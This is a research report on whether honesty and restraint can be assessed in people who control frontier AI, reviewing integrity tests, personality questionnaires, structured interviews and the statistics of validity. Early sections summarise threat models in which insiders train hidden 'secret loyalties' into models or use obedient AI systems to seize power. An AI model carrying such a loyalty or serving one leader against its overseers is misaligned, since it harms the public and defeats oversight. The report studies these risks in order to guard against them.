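# Can Trustworthiness Be Assessed in People Given Control over Frontier AI?

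## Who would be assessed, for what, and how prediction is measured

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Within each company, a small number of people decide how to train the systems, what safeguards to add and who may use them. Governments and firms have long checked the character of people in comparable positions, such as bank directors, intelligence officers and the crews who handle nuclear weapons. Vetting means checking a person's character, by any method, before or while they hold a position of trust. It rests on the assumption that people show signs of honesty and restraint that an assessor can detect in advance. Researchers have tested that assumption for decades, though almost never on people like the heads of AI companies.

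### The people and the harm they could do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, gives the CEO, or someone the CEO designates, every final decision on whether to release a model and how much remaining risk to accept. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and makes recommendations, but the CEO appoints its members and chair and may decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

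Anthropic divides the authority somewhat more. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves decisions to develop or deploy a model. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that also elects some of the directors. If the case for going ahead rests partly on how little risk a model adds to what other developers already impose, both the board and the Trust must approve, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

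An executive in such a position could do a lot of damage without breaking into anything. He or she could keep a worrying test result from the board, assure a regulator that a safeguard works when the engineers have said otherwise, or use the company's strongest internal systems for private purposes. Directors are supposed to prevent this, but they depend on information from the people they oversee, and they can also ignore a warning or hide a financial interest. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the safety committee of OpenAI's board "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. Even if it does, the directors must be willing to use that power.

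Technical staff may have dangerous access even without formal authority. Someone with the right permissions could obtain the model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Others could switch off protections or tamper with training data. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The most worrying kind of subversion is a "secret loyalty", in which the model pursues the attacker's goals across many situations without any trigger. IAPS judged cruder hidden behaviours already feasible and thought secret loyalties possible in the near future.

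All of these people are insiders, meaning anyone whose job gives them authorised access to an organisation's systems, secrets or decisions. Anthropic's concern about insiders depends on what the model can do. In May 2025 the company did not require its security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, because it judged that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from outside users. For systems that can automate AI research, its 2026 policy recommends controls on every insider, including the CEO. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

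Business fraud gives some idea of how harm grows with rank. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated. Owners and executives made up 16% of the offenders, but the median loss in their cases was $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees.

The main worry with frontier AI is an illegal seizure of power, not financial loss. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why it matters that so few people control the technology. Anyone trying to seize a state illegally has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the offices, and some attempts failed because enough of them refused. AI systems that can do the same work remove the need for their cooperation. A leader could staff an institution with systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside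 a developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a small group could keep for itself capabilities in strategy, hacking or weapons design that nobody else can match.

This is an argument about what could happen, without a measured probability. It depends on AI becoming good enough to replace most of the helpers, and it is strongest if one or two projects pull far ahead of the rest. It also doesn't follow that vetting is the remedy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly recommend rules and technical checks: models that refuse to help anyone stage a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the strongest systems. But somebody has to write those rules, commission the audits and act on the results, so the character of the people in charge still matters.

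### What trustworthiness consists of

Trustworthiness in these jobs has to cover at least truthfulness, keeping commitments, restraint with power, and resistance to bribery or coercion. Each of these requires different evidence, so trustworthiness is too broad to test as a single trait.

Truthfulness is the simplest to assess in principle, since an assessor can compare what someone said with what the documents show. Commitments are harder to assess. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if the capability of its models far outstripped safety research. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Critics can fairly call the change a broken promise, and defenders can reply that the company announced it openly and gave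 its reasons. Both may be right, because the episode counts against the company on commitments but not on truthfulness, a distinction that a single mark for "integrity" would hide.

Assessors can see how someone uses power only if that person has held some. A researcher who has never run anything has had no chance to abuse a position, so an assessor can learn little from their clean history. Resistance to bribery or coercion depends on circumstances as well as character. An honest engineer with large debts, or with relatives within reach of a foreign security service, may give in to pressure that a less scrupulous colleague never faces. Circumstances also change after hiring, so a check on them goes out of date.

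Some statistical evidence supports treating kinds of misconduct separately. Berry, Ones and Sackett (2007), in *Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance, and their common correlates*, pooled earlier research on misconduct against colleagues and against the organisation, and found a correlation of .62 between the two. People who do one tend to do the other, but the overlap is far from complete.

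Competence is also distinct from trustworthiness, since a brilliant engineer may lie and a scrupulous director may not understand what her engineers tell her. Loyalty to an employer can conflict with trustworthiness. An employee who goes to a regulator because the chief executive has misled the board is disloyal in the ordinary sense but trustworthy in the sense that matters here. Much of the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups* comes from people or AI systems being too loyal to one leader.

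### Validity and its corrections

To test a screening method, researchers compare people's scores with their conduct. The correlation between a score at selection and later conduct is the method's validity. It runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). Suppose that 200 people take a test, that half of them pass, and that half of the 200 later behave badly. With a validity of .30 the result looks like this:

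| | Behaved well | Behaved badly |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test (100) | 65 | 35 |
| Flagged as a risk (100) | 35 | 65 |

Coin tosses would put about 50 people in each cell, so a test with a validity of .30 classifies 15 more people in each hundred correctly than chance would. The 35 people the test flagged who behaved well are false positives. The base rate, meaning the share of the group that commits the misconduct, is 50% in this example, which is far too high for serious misconduct. When the base rate is low, false positives can easily outnumber the offenders a screen catches.

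Researchers often adjust observed correlations upward for known flaws in the data and publish the results as corrected validities. One flaw is that measures of conduct are unreliable, because two supervisors rating the same person will disagree. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is 1 when ratings contain no random error. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites average reliabilities of .61 for performance ratings in non-managerial jobs and .46 in managerial ones. An observed correlation of .20 therefore becomes about .26 for non-managers and .29 for managers. The figure for managers is higher only because their ratings are less reliable.

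The other flaw is range restriction. If an employer hires only the better-scoring half of applicants, nobody finds out how the rest would have behaved, and the correlation between scores and behavior is weaker among those hired than it would be in the whole pool. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculate that hiring the top half on a test shrinks the spread of scores to 60% of its original size. Correcting for this raises the observed validity by 67%, for example from .12 to .20.

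That correction is legitimate when the employer hired people based on the test, but in most validation studies the employer did not. Sackett and colleagues estimate that about 80% of studies are "concurrent", meaning that researchers gave the test to people who already had the job and had been hired some other way. The range of scores in such a group has usually shrunk very little, so the proper correction is generally below 10%. Earlier reviewers had applied the large correction to every study. When Sackett and colleagues recalculated, the average validity of many selection methods fell by .10 to .20. Concurrent studies also don't test whether scores predict later conduct, because they measure scores and conduct at roughly the same time.

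### What counts as misconduct

Each validity figure also depends on how the researchers found out what people did. Studies in this field often measure counterproductive work behaviour, meaning theft, lying, rule-breaking, absence and other conduct that harms an employer or colleagues. Researchers can ask employees themselves, who know what they have done and admit to more of it than their colleagues and supervisors report. But someone who lies on the selection test can also lie on the follow-up questionnaire, and hardly anyone will admit a serious fraud to a researcher.

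Supervisors have less reason to conceal an employee's misconduct, but they see only part of it. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a pooled analysis covering 37,752 people, found that supervisors and employees agree poorly even about the employees' job performance, with a correlation of .22 between their ratings, or .34 after correction. They seem to agree better about counterproductive behaviour. But a chief executive's only supervisor is a board, which sees largely what the chief executive shows it.

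Unlike questionnaires, official records usually cover misconduct that is serious and reasonably certain, but they capture very little of it. In the cases ACFE collected, the typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. Employers referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. That is about 39% of all the cases, so a criminal records check would miss roughly six in ten of these frauds, even though a professional had investigated every one. Among employers that did not go to the police, 51% cited internal discipline as a reason and 35% cited fear of bad publicity.

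Some misconduct is never discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large listed US companies and collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. These companies then had new auditors and faced closer scrutiny from journalists and short sellers. The paper compares how often frauds that had begun before the scandal came to light at these companies and at others. It concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds surface in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

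The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other firms, which earlier accounting research supports. It is also an upper bound, since even intense scrutiny leaves some frauds hidden. The cases are alleged frauds that ended in settlements, and they concern companies rather than individuals. Still, if the figure for executives is close to a third, a study that relies on records counts most offenders as honest.

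Undetected misconduct can make a screen's measured validity too low or too high. In a hypothetical group of 900 executives, 90 commit fraud and 30 of them get caught. A screen had flagged half of the 90 in advance, along with a fifth of the 810 honest executives. Its validity is .21 when measured against what the executives really did. Measured against who got caught, it drops to .12 if detection was a matter of luck. But if the screen picks out careless people, and careless people are the ones who get caught, all 30 might be among those it flagged, and its measured validity would rise to .34. The usual corrections cannot fix this, because they assume that errors in the measure of conduct are random, and skilled concealment produces errors that are not.

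### Ordinary employees and minor offences

The larger difficulty is that most of the research concerns other people and other offences. QIC-WD's *Counterproductive Work Behavior*, a research summary for child welfare agencies, refers readers who want to measure such behaviour to the Workplace Deviance Scale, which Rebecca Bennett and Sandra Robinson published in 2000. The scale covers falsified receipts and leaked confidential information, but also daydreaming, littering, long breaks and coming in late, so a test that predicts a high total score may mostly be predicting lateness.

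Much of the best-known evidence does not isolate misconduct. Sackett and colleagues based their revised validity figures on studies of overall job performance, and it is often unclear whether honesty affected the ratings. Of the methods they reviewed, only assessment centres, in which observers score candidates on simulated work tasks, are used mainly for managerial jobs. Even a study of misconduct in general would mostly cover the common kinds. Among the frauds that ACFE recorded, theft and misuse of an employer's assets appeared in 90% of cases, with a median loss of $100,000. Falsified financial statements, which are more like misleading a board or a regulator, appeared in 6%, with a median loss of $1 million. Whether findings drawn mostly from the first kind apply to the second is a guess.

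Studying the people who control frontier AI would not easily settle whether their trustworthiness can be predicted, because there are so few of them. If researchers followed 100 leaders of AI companies for years and found a validity of .20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to .38. That interval would not account for any misconduct the leaders had hidden.

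## Validation studies of integrity and personality tests

An integrity test is a questionnaire meant to predict dishonest or harmful conduct at work. Some date from the early 1950s, and by 1989 American employers were using more than forty. The tests are quick and cheap, so an AI company could give one to every engineer and director. Employers also use general personality questionnaires for the same purpose. Many studies have compared scores on both kinds of test with people's conduct, but the results vary widely and depend heavily on who reports the misconduct.

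### Open and disguised tests

"Overt" integrity tests contain undisguised questions about theft and rule-breaking. For example, candidates might have to say whether they agree that almost everyone who handles an employer's cash eventually pockets some of it. The assumption is that people who steal regard stealing as common and forgivable. Some overt tests also include direct questions about past conduct, such as "What is the total value of the goods you have taken from employers?"

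"Personality-based" tests hide their purpose. A candidate might have to agree or disagree with "I get restless when a day goes exactly as planned". One answer means very little, but the scoring is supposed to detect impulsiveness, carelessness or hostility across many answers. The designers wanted to predict absence, violence and drug use as well as theft. Publishers say their tests measure quite different things, from moral reasoning to energy level. In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) suspected that the personality-based tests all measure conscientiousness, meaning dependability, carefulness and responsibility.

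If they are right, neither kind of test suits frontier AI well. An engineer who means to copy model weights will know the right answer to a question about stealing. The purpose of a disguised test is harder to see, but someone who can plan a theft over several months may well be conscientious in the ordinary sense.

### Two reviews with different answers

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), by Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt, was the first meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis of earlier studies) to cover integrity tests as a whole. It combines 665 validity coefficients from 576,460 data points, and its best-known result is a corrected validity of .41 for supervisors' ratings of job performance. The 1992 version, a technical report for the US Defense Personnel Security Research Center, covers misconduct in more detail. Although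 the client was military, about three quarters of the coefficients came from service industries, especially shops.

The average corrected validity for misconduct of all kinds was .47, but this average combines very different studies. In many of them, people took the test and admitted to misconduct at about the same time. Among employees who took an overt test, the corrected correlation with admissions of general misconduct was .99. This means that people who describe rule-breaking as normal on one questionnaire also admit to breaking rules on another, which is not evidence that the test predicts later misconduct.

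Ones and colleagues gave most weight to studies that tested job applicants and later gathered evidence of misconduct from records or supervisors. In those studies, overt tests had a validity of .39 for predicting misconduct in general, and personality-based tests had a validity of .29. For theft alone, the offence studied that is closest to copying model weights, the validity of overt tests was only .13. Records of theft may be unreliable, but correcting for this under a very pessimistic assumption would raise the figure only to .20. The researchers had no data on how well personality-based tests predict theft alone.

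Nearly twenty years later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, repeated the exercise. Other researchers had complained about weak methods in this field and about its dependence on unpublished data from the companies that sell the tests. The new review covered 104 studies with 134 separate samples, and test publishers had written about half of the studies. Its averages were lower, although both reviews found much higher validities when people reported their own misconduct:

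| How researchers measured misconduct | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | .47 | .32 |
| Self-reports | .58 | .42 |
| Records and reports by others | .32 | .15 (records), .11 (others' reports) |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Ones and colleagues corrected for range restriction as well as for unreliable measures of conduct. Still, the differences within each column are large. In the earlier example of 200 people, a test with a validity of .42 would correctly classify 21 more people per hundred than chance. A test with a validity of .15 would correctly classify seven or eight more, and one with a validity of .11 five or six more.

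Self-reports may inflate validity because the same person is equally frank or guarded on the test and the self-report. Records may also deflate it because they miss so much. Ones and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, citing research in which juvenile delinquents' admissions correlated about .50 with their actual behaviour. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. For executives, though, the self-report figure is less useful than the records figure, since those who pose the most concern are unlikely to admit much.

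### The dispute of 2012

The lower figures led to a dispute in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, concluded that the new review's findings could not be considered accurate or reliable. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) stood by the findings in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*.

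Much of the argument was over which studies to count. Ones and colleagues complained that the new review used only part of the available data, and that some of its scales were not integrity tests. Including irrelevant scales could have lowered the average validity. Van Iddekinge and colleagues answered that they had chosen studies to address a specific question, how well integrity tests predict the behaviour of individuals at work. Only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 review met their criteria. They also analysed some of the kinds of study they had excluded and found suspiciously high validities, up to .80 where researchers had compared test scores with polygraph (lie-detector) results.

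The new review's decision to leave out studies that compared tests with polygraph results looks right, because a polygraph result is not a measure of conduct at work. Ones and colleagues had themselves written in 1992 that agreement with a polygraph is not, on its own, convincing evidence that a test works in hiring. But leaving those studies out doesn't settle whether the review included scales that did not belong there.

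Researchers also disagreed about whether commercial interest had biased the results. In the new review, the corrected validity for job performance was .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in all other studies. This difference raises the suspicion that publishers report the results that help them sell tests. Ones and colleagues objected that the comparison cannot prove bias, because other explanations are possible and even likely. For instance, a publisher might have access to more real applicants than a university researcher does. In their 1992 report, they had also compared the validities of published and unpublished studies and found practically no difference.

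That check doesn't remove the suspicion, because test companies also publish studies and can choose which of their unpublished results to send to a reviewer. But the gap between .27 and .12 concerns job performance, and assuming that publishers' figures for misconduct are equally inflated would be a guess.

Ones and colleagues also raised statistical objections, arguing that the new review had mishandled the corrections for range restriction and had failed to separate overlapping influences. The complaint about overlap has some merit. In the 1992 data, studies that used admissions had mostly measured test scores and conduct at the same time, so comparing self-reports with records partly means comparing two study designs, one of which involves no prediction. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied that other statistical choices would have made little or no difference to their results. In their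 original review, an illustrative correction for range restriction had raised the validity for job performance only from .15 to .18.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to find out why the reviews disagreed. They focused on the most relevant studies in each review, which tested applicants, followed them up later and did not rely on self-reports, but the difference remained. They thought the rules for excluding studies, the statistical corrections and chance were all unlikely explanations. They could not trace the cause because neither review team had documented every figure it used.

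The difference between the two reviews was still unexplained a decade later, when Sackett and colleagues compared their estimates for job performance in a 2022 review of selection methods. Each estimate came from just over twenty studies with roughly 7,000 applicants in total. The average observed correlation was .25 in the older review and .11 in the newer one, and correction raised these to .44 and .18. The older review had originally reported a corrected figure of .41, but Sackett and colleagues replaced its correction for range restriction with one that better fitted the studies. They considered both reviews to be of high quality, so they averaged the two corrected figures to get .31.

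That puts integrity tests level with tests of cognitive ability and below structured interviews, which have an estimated validity of .42. But the figure is an average of two reviews' estimates, and there is no particular reason to think the true value lies halfway between them. Validity also seems to vary a lot between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it would be below .05 in about one setting in ten.

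Like Sackett and colleagues' other estimates, the .31 is for job performance, not misconduct. For misconduct found in records or reported by other people, average correlations range from .11 in the newer review to .39 for overt tests in the studies that Ones and colleagues trusted most. An AI company that buys a test cannot know where in this range the test's validity will fall, and test publishers own some of the data that might explain the range.

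### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism, extraversion and openness. People who score low on the first two tend to commit more misconduct. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 meta-analysis that found corrected correlations with misconduct of −.37 for conscientiousness and −.36 for agreeableness. Together the five traits explained about 19% of the variance in misconduct, equivalent to a validity of about .44 (the square root of .19). General personality questionnaires appear to predict misconduct about as well as purpose-built integrity tests, but here, too, much of the evidence on misconduct is self-reported.

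Some researchers think the Big Five leave out the trait that matters most for honesty. The rival HEXACO model has a sixth trait, Honesty-Humility, the tendency to be genuine and fair in dealing with others. In *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model*, Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues (2020) pooled 29 studies of HEXACO traits and misconduct, then reanalysed the data from nine of them, with 2,570 participants. One component of Honesty-Humility, called Fairness, explained almost as much of the variance in misconduct as all six traits combined.

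The practical advantage is that a few questions could replace a long questionnaire. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because Fairness in this model means a tendency to avoid fraud, which makes a Fairness scale similar to an overt integrity test. Seven of the nine studies measured misconduct with Bennett and Robinson's Workplace Deviance Scale, which also counts petty offences. In four of the nine, participants answered the personality and misconduct questions at the same time.

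Other questionnaires measure harmful traits directly. The best known measure the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude to other people) and psychopathy. According to a 2012 meta-analysis that Boudreaux and colleagues cite, the three traits together explained about 28% of the variance in misconduct at work, equivalent to a validity of about .53. Narcissism was the strongest predictor when the researchers considered all three at once, and the effect of psychopathy was weaker and less consistent. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis, which found that people with more psychopathic traits did their tasks less well and showed more counterproductive behaviour.

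Part of this link is true by definition, because psychologists count antisocial behaviour as part of psychopathy. The larger problem with using these questionnaires to test AI executives for malevolence is that they generally rely on self-reports. Ratings by colleagues would avoid that problem, but they have other weaknesses.

*Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (Wilmot, Ones and Wiernik, 2026) is the source of the idea that single traits are the wrong thing to look at. It draws on 46 articles that pooled more than 1,200 studies and 850,000 participants to examine how the Big Five relate to 62 variables, inside work and outside it. For each variable, it compares the predictive value of the general level of a person's trait scores with that of their pattern, meaning which traits are high or low relative to the others. Two people can have the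 same average score even if one is self-disciplined and hostile and the other is impulsive and kind. Pattern accounted for most of the prediction.

Wilmot (2026), in *The Personality Patterns That Predict Counterproductive Behavior*, sorts the patterns into four groups, calls the people in them drifters, escapists, rule breakers and bullies, and advises employers to screen for whole profiles when they hire or promote. This advice goes further than the evidence. The synthesis combined correlations that other researchers had published. It did not test applicants' profiles and then track their conduct, so it cannot show how many rule breakers such a test would catch or how many honest people it would wrongly flag.

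The synthesis also combines different kinds of outcomes, with smoking, casual sex and excessive phone use included alongside theft and deception. In the supplement, Wilmot and colleagues describe most of the variables as self-reported. They checked carefully for publication bias, and all 26 of the meta-analyses that had tested for it reported either none or a negligible amount. This is reassuring about the literature as a whole, but it doesn't show whether people were truthful about themselves.

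Boudreaux and colleagues followed people over time to test two commercial questionnaires. The Hogan Personality Inventory covers ordinary traits, and the Hogan Development Survey covers tendencies that can derail a career under stress, such as attention-seeking, impulsive risk-taking and passive resistance. Three of the four researchers work for Hogan Assessment Systems, which produces both questionnaires. They declare no conflict of interest, but the company benefits if its products appear to predict misconduct. The company keeps the raw data private for proprietary reasons, so outsiders cannot recheck them.

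The researchers recruited 762 people through two websites for paid online tasks, and about 700 remained in the analysis. Roughly six months after the first personality questionnaire, participants reported how often they had committed eleven kinds of misconduct. The 18 personality scales together explained 8% to 16% of the variance in each kind, equivalent to validities of about .28 to .40. They explained 15% of the variance in misuse of information, which includes falsifying company records. The best single predictor of this misuse was a scale for covert defiance, with a correlation of .27.

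Even these modest figures are probably too high. With 18 scales and about 700 people, chance alone would explain 2% or 3% of the variance. The questions about misconduct didn't specify a period, so some of the admitted misconduct may have happened before people took the personality tests. Very few participants admitted to anything serious. The average score on the theft scale was 11.1, where 10 meant "never" for every item and 50 was the maximum.

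Low ambition was one of the three strongest predictors of admitted theft. That may well be true of people who do paid tasks online, but using it to screen candidates would favour almost anyone who has risen to run an AI company.

### Faking and coaching

Job applicants have a reason to look good on these tests, and they do seem to adjust their answers accordingly. In the 1992 data, the correlation between overt test scores and admissions of general misconduct was .99 among employees but only .46 among applicants. For admissions of theft, it was .54 among employees and .42 among applicants. Ones and colleagues took this to mean that employees, who already have the job, are more willing to admit bad behaviour. Wilmot and colleagues count faking by applicants as a counterproductive behaviour, but an employer sees only the answers and cannot easily tell who has faked them.

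The usual reply is that the tests keep some validity anyway. The figures of .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based tests came from real applicants, who had the normal reasons to exaggerate their virtues. Ones and colleagues concluded that whatever distortion occurs does not seem to destroy validity. This is good evidence against the claim that integrity tests are worthless in real hiring, but much weaker evidence that a determined deceiver couldn't beat one, because a correlation describes a whole group and can hold even if the test completely misjudges a few people.

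Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs and take a test with a validity of .30. Ten of them would behave very badly if hired (two standard deviations worse than average), but they have learned to answer like model employees and score two standard deviations above the average. The validity across the whole group falls only to about .25, a drop that a researcher might not notice. Yet if the company hires the 50 people with the highest scores, all ten deceivers will be among them, making up 20% of the new staff compared with 1% of the applicants.

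The example assumes that the deceivers are skilled, which most dishonest applicants for a shop job probably are not. Candidates for a senior post at an AI company would have more ability and more to gain, and they could pay for coaching. Coaching differs from the spontaneous exaggeration of ordinary applicants, so validities from groups in which few people were coached cannot show how a test would perform if everyone were. Overt tests are likely to be easier to rehearse because the desired answers are obvious. For personality-based tests, a coach would need to know the scoring, or at least guess that the employer wants someone steady and careful.

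### Senior executives in the samples

Ones and colleagues found that integrity tests predicted misconduct better in highly complex jobs, where the corrected validity was .68, than in simple ones, where it was .43. They had expected the opposite, partly because people in complex jobs might be better at faking. They suggested, as pure speculation, that people in complex jobs have less supervision and so more opportunity to misbehave, which makes their misconduct easier to measure.

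This is the most encouraging result in the literature for testing AI researchers and engineers, but the evidence for it is limited. It rests on 21 coefficients and 2,246 people, from a database of hundreds of thousands of data points. About two thirds of the studies of misconduct did not report enough about the jobs for Ones and colleagues to classify them. The high figure may also be partly due to studies that used self-reports or measured the outcome at the same time as they gave the test, because job complexity was not included in the analysis that separated those influences.

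Complex jobs also don't necessarily carry much power. Neither Ones and colleagues nor Van Iddekinge and colleagues give a separate figure for senior executives in their summaries of results. The people tested may have included a few executives, but the averages would mostly reflect other workers. A founder who still runs the company may never have applied for a job there, and so may have had no occasion to take a test.

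Personality research comes slightly closer to studying people in charge. Two of the behaviours in the synthesis by Wilmot and colleagues are leadership styles, assessed through other people's ratings of the leaders. One is "passive leadership", in which a manager steps in only when problems have become serious. The other is "management by exception", in which a manager sets standards and acts only when someone departs from them. Both describe how actively managers supervise others, and neither involves lying to a board or abusing power.

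## Validation studies of interviews

Founders and directors may never take an integrity test, but hardly anyone gets a job without an interview. An interviewer can ask about a particular event, press for details and watch how the candidate reacts. Research gives good reason to think that careful interviews predict job performance. There is much less evidence that they predict honesty, and most people are poor at telling when a stranger is lying.

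### Fixed questions and fixed scoring

In an ordinary interview, the interviewer decides what to ask and forms a general impression. A structured interview uses the same job-related questions for every candidate and fixed rules for scoring the answers. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) discusses fifteen features that add structure. Some concern the content, such as basing questions on an analysis of the job and limiting follow-up questions. Others concern the evaluation, such as scoring each answer separately and combining the scores with a formula.

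Few interviews have all of these features. Levashina and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of 104 structured interviews and found about six features per interview on average. Only 74% of the descriptions mentioned asking everyone the same questions, 66% rating scales with written examples, and 4% stopping interviewers from discussing candidates between interviews. Some articles may have left out details, but the label "structured" covers a wide range of practice.

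Structured interviews mostly use two types of question. Past-behaviour questions ask what candidates did in a real situation, on the theory that people tend to repeat themselves. Situational questions ask what they would do in a hypothetical one, on the theory that intentions predict actions. A company hiring a head of safety testing might ask one of each:

| | Past behaviour | Hypothetical situation |
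|---|---|---|
| Question | "Tell us about a problem you found that your boss did not want to hear about. What did you do?" | "Two days before a launch, a test suggests that a safeguard fails. The chief executive wants the result kept from the board until you have repeated the test. What do you do?" |
| 5 points | Reported it promptly and in full, and can name someone who would confirm this | Gives the board the result now and explains how uncertain it is |
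| 3 points | Reported it late or left out the worst part | Objects, but lets the chief executive decide |
| 1 point | Kept quiet | Withholds the result |

The hypothetical question contains a dilemma, because obeying the chief executive means withholding information from the board. The inventors of situational questions considered a dilemma essential. In one of their examples, sawmill workers had to choose between going to work and caring for ill relatives. The dilemma is supposed to disguise which answer scores well, but Levashina and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether it does. Most candidates could probably guess which answer scores well on the question about the chief executive.

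Past-behaviour questions seem to predict job performance slightly better than situational ones. One meta-analysis that Levashina and colleagues cite found average uncorrected validities of .31 for past-behaviour questions and .26 for situational questions. The gap was wider in complex jobs, at .31 against .18, although another meta-analysis found a smaller difference. A likely reason for the advantage is that situational questions mainly measure whether candidates know what they ought to do. Measuring this is useful when hiring an engineer to handle equipment failures, but much less useful for assessing integrity, because a dishonest executive also knows that the board should hear about a failed safeguard.

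### Job performance and misconduct

Sackett and colleagues estimate the validity of structured interviews at .42, the highest among common methods of predicting job performance, but the lead is small. A summary from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists in the United States, lists job knowledge tests at .40, scored questionnaires about a candidate's background at .38 and work samples at .33. According to the same summary, the validity of structured interviews varies a lot around the average.

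Some of this variation comes from how employers run the interviews, and some comes from how the studies are designed. In a meta-analysis of past-behaviour interviews that Levashina and colleagues describe, the average validity was .35 with written scoring examples and .26 without them. Validities were about .10 lower in studies that followed applicants after their interviews than in studies of existing employees. Employees can draw on their current work when they answer, and they have less reason than applicants to distort the truth.

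An older review suggests that interviews aimed at character are among the less valid kinds. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) analysed 245 validity coefficients from 86,311 people. Structured interviews had a corrected validity of .44, compared with .33 for unstructured ones. But "psychological" interviews, which try to assess personal traits, had lower validity than interviews about hypothetical situations or about the job.

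All of these figures are for performance at work or in training, or for how long people stayed. Levashina and colleagues say that structured interviews can also predict ethical behaviour, and give one example, a 1997 study by John Hollwitz and Donna Pawlowski of a structured interview designed to assess integrity. Hollwitz wrote in *Investigations of a structured interview for pre-employment integrity screening* that very little research had looked at whether interviews are useful for assessing integrity. A later article, *Work Values, Cognitive Strategies, and Applicant Reactions in a Structured Pre-Employment Interview* (Pawlowski and Hollwitz, 2000), examined how applicants respond to such an interview, which is a separate question from whether it identifies dishonest people.

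Research on integrity interviews seems to have remained scarce. *Text-Based Unethical Behavior Forecasting*, Yeonjeong Kim's 2017 doctoral dissertation, still described it as unknown whether people can detect a stranger's tendency to behave unethically. The validity of integrity tests is still disputed after hundreds of studies, so one or two studies of an integrity interview cannot settle much.

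*Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) is a meta-analysis of how well interviews meant to measure distinct qualities predict task performance and "contextual" performance, which includes helping colleagues. *Are Job Interviews Failing Us?* (Recruiting News Network, 2024), a trade article about the research, reports that the sample included more than 30,000 people and that interviews were equally mediocre at predicting both kinds of performance.

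The article also claims that interviews do not predict performance at all, which is too strong. It says that they explain about 9% of the variance, which is equivalent to a validity of .30, modest but well above zero. It does not make clear whether the 9% figure comes from the meta-analysis. The more worrying possibility for vetting is that interviewers cannot separate one quality from another, in which case a high score for integrity may mostly mean that the candidate interviews well. Even a good prediction of contextual performance would not show whether a candidate can be trusted, because someone who helps colleagues may also embezzle.

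### How candidates work out what to say

Psychologists call attempts to influence an interviewer's opinion "impression management". It includes smiling, flattery, and citing real or invented achievements. Almost all applicants do some of it, even in structured interviews. Levashina and Campion (2007) found that most of the undergraduate job applicants they studied had used deceptive forms, such as exaggerating their experience or hiding something unfavourable.

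Structuring an interview reduces how much candidates benefit from trying to impress the interviewer, but doesn't eliminate it. According to a meta-analysis that Levashina and colleagues cite, the correlation between verbal tactics for impressing the interviewer and interview ratings is .27 in loosely structured interviews and .17 in highly structured ones. For non-verbal tactics, such as smiling and eye contact, it is .40 and .30.

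Candidates can often infer from a question what the interviewer wants to measure. Someone asked about a past mistake, for example, can easily tell that the answer should include some remorse and a lesson learned. König and colleagues (2007) found that applicants who were better at identifying what an interview measured also got higher ratings. Levashina and Campion found that follow-up questions increased lying, although they had expected a decrease. Applicants later explained that they had taken a follow-up as a hint about which answers mattered.

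Asking everyone the same questions creates another problem, because former candidates can post them online. Someone applying to run an AI company could also ask people who know the board about the questions.

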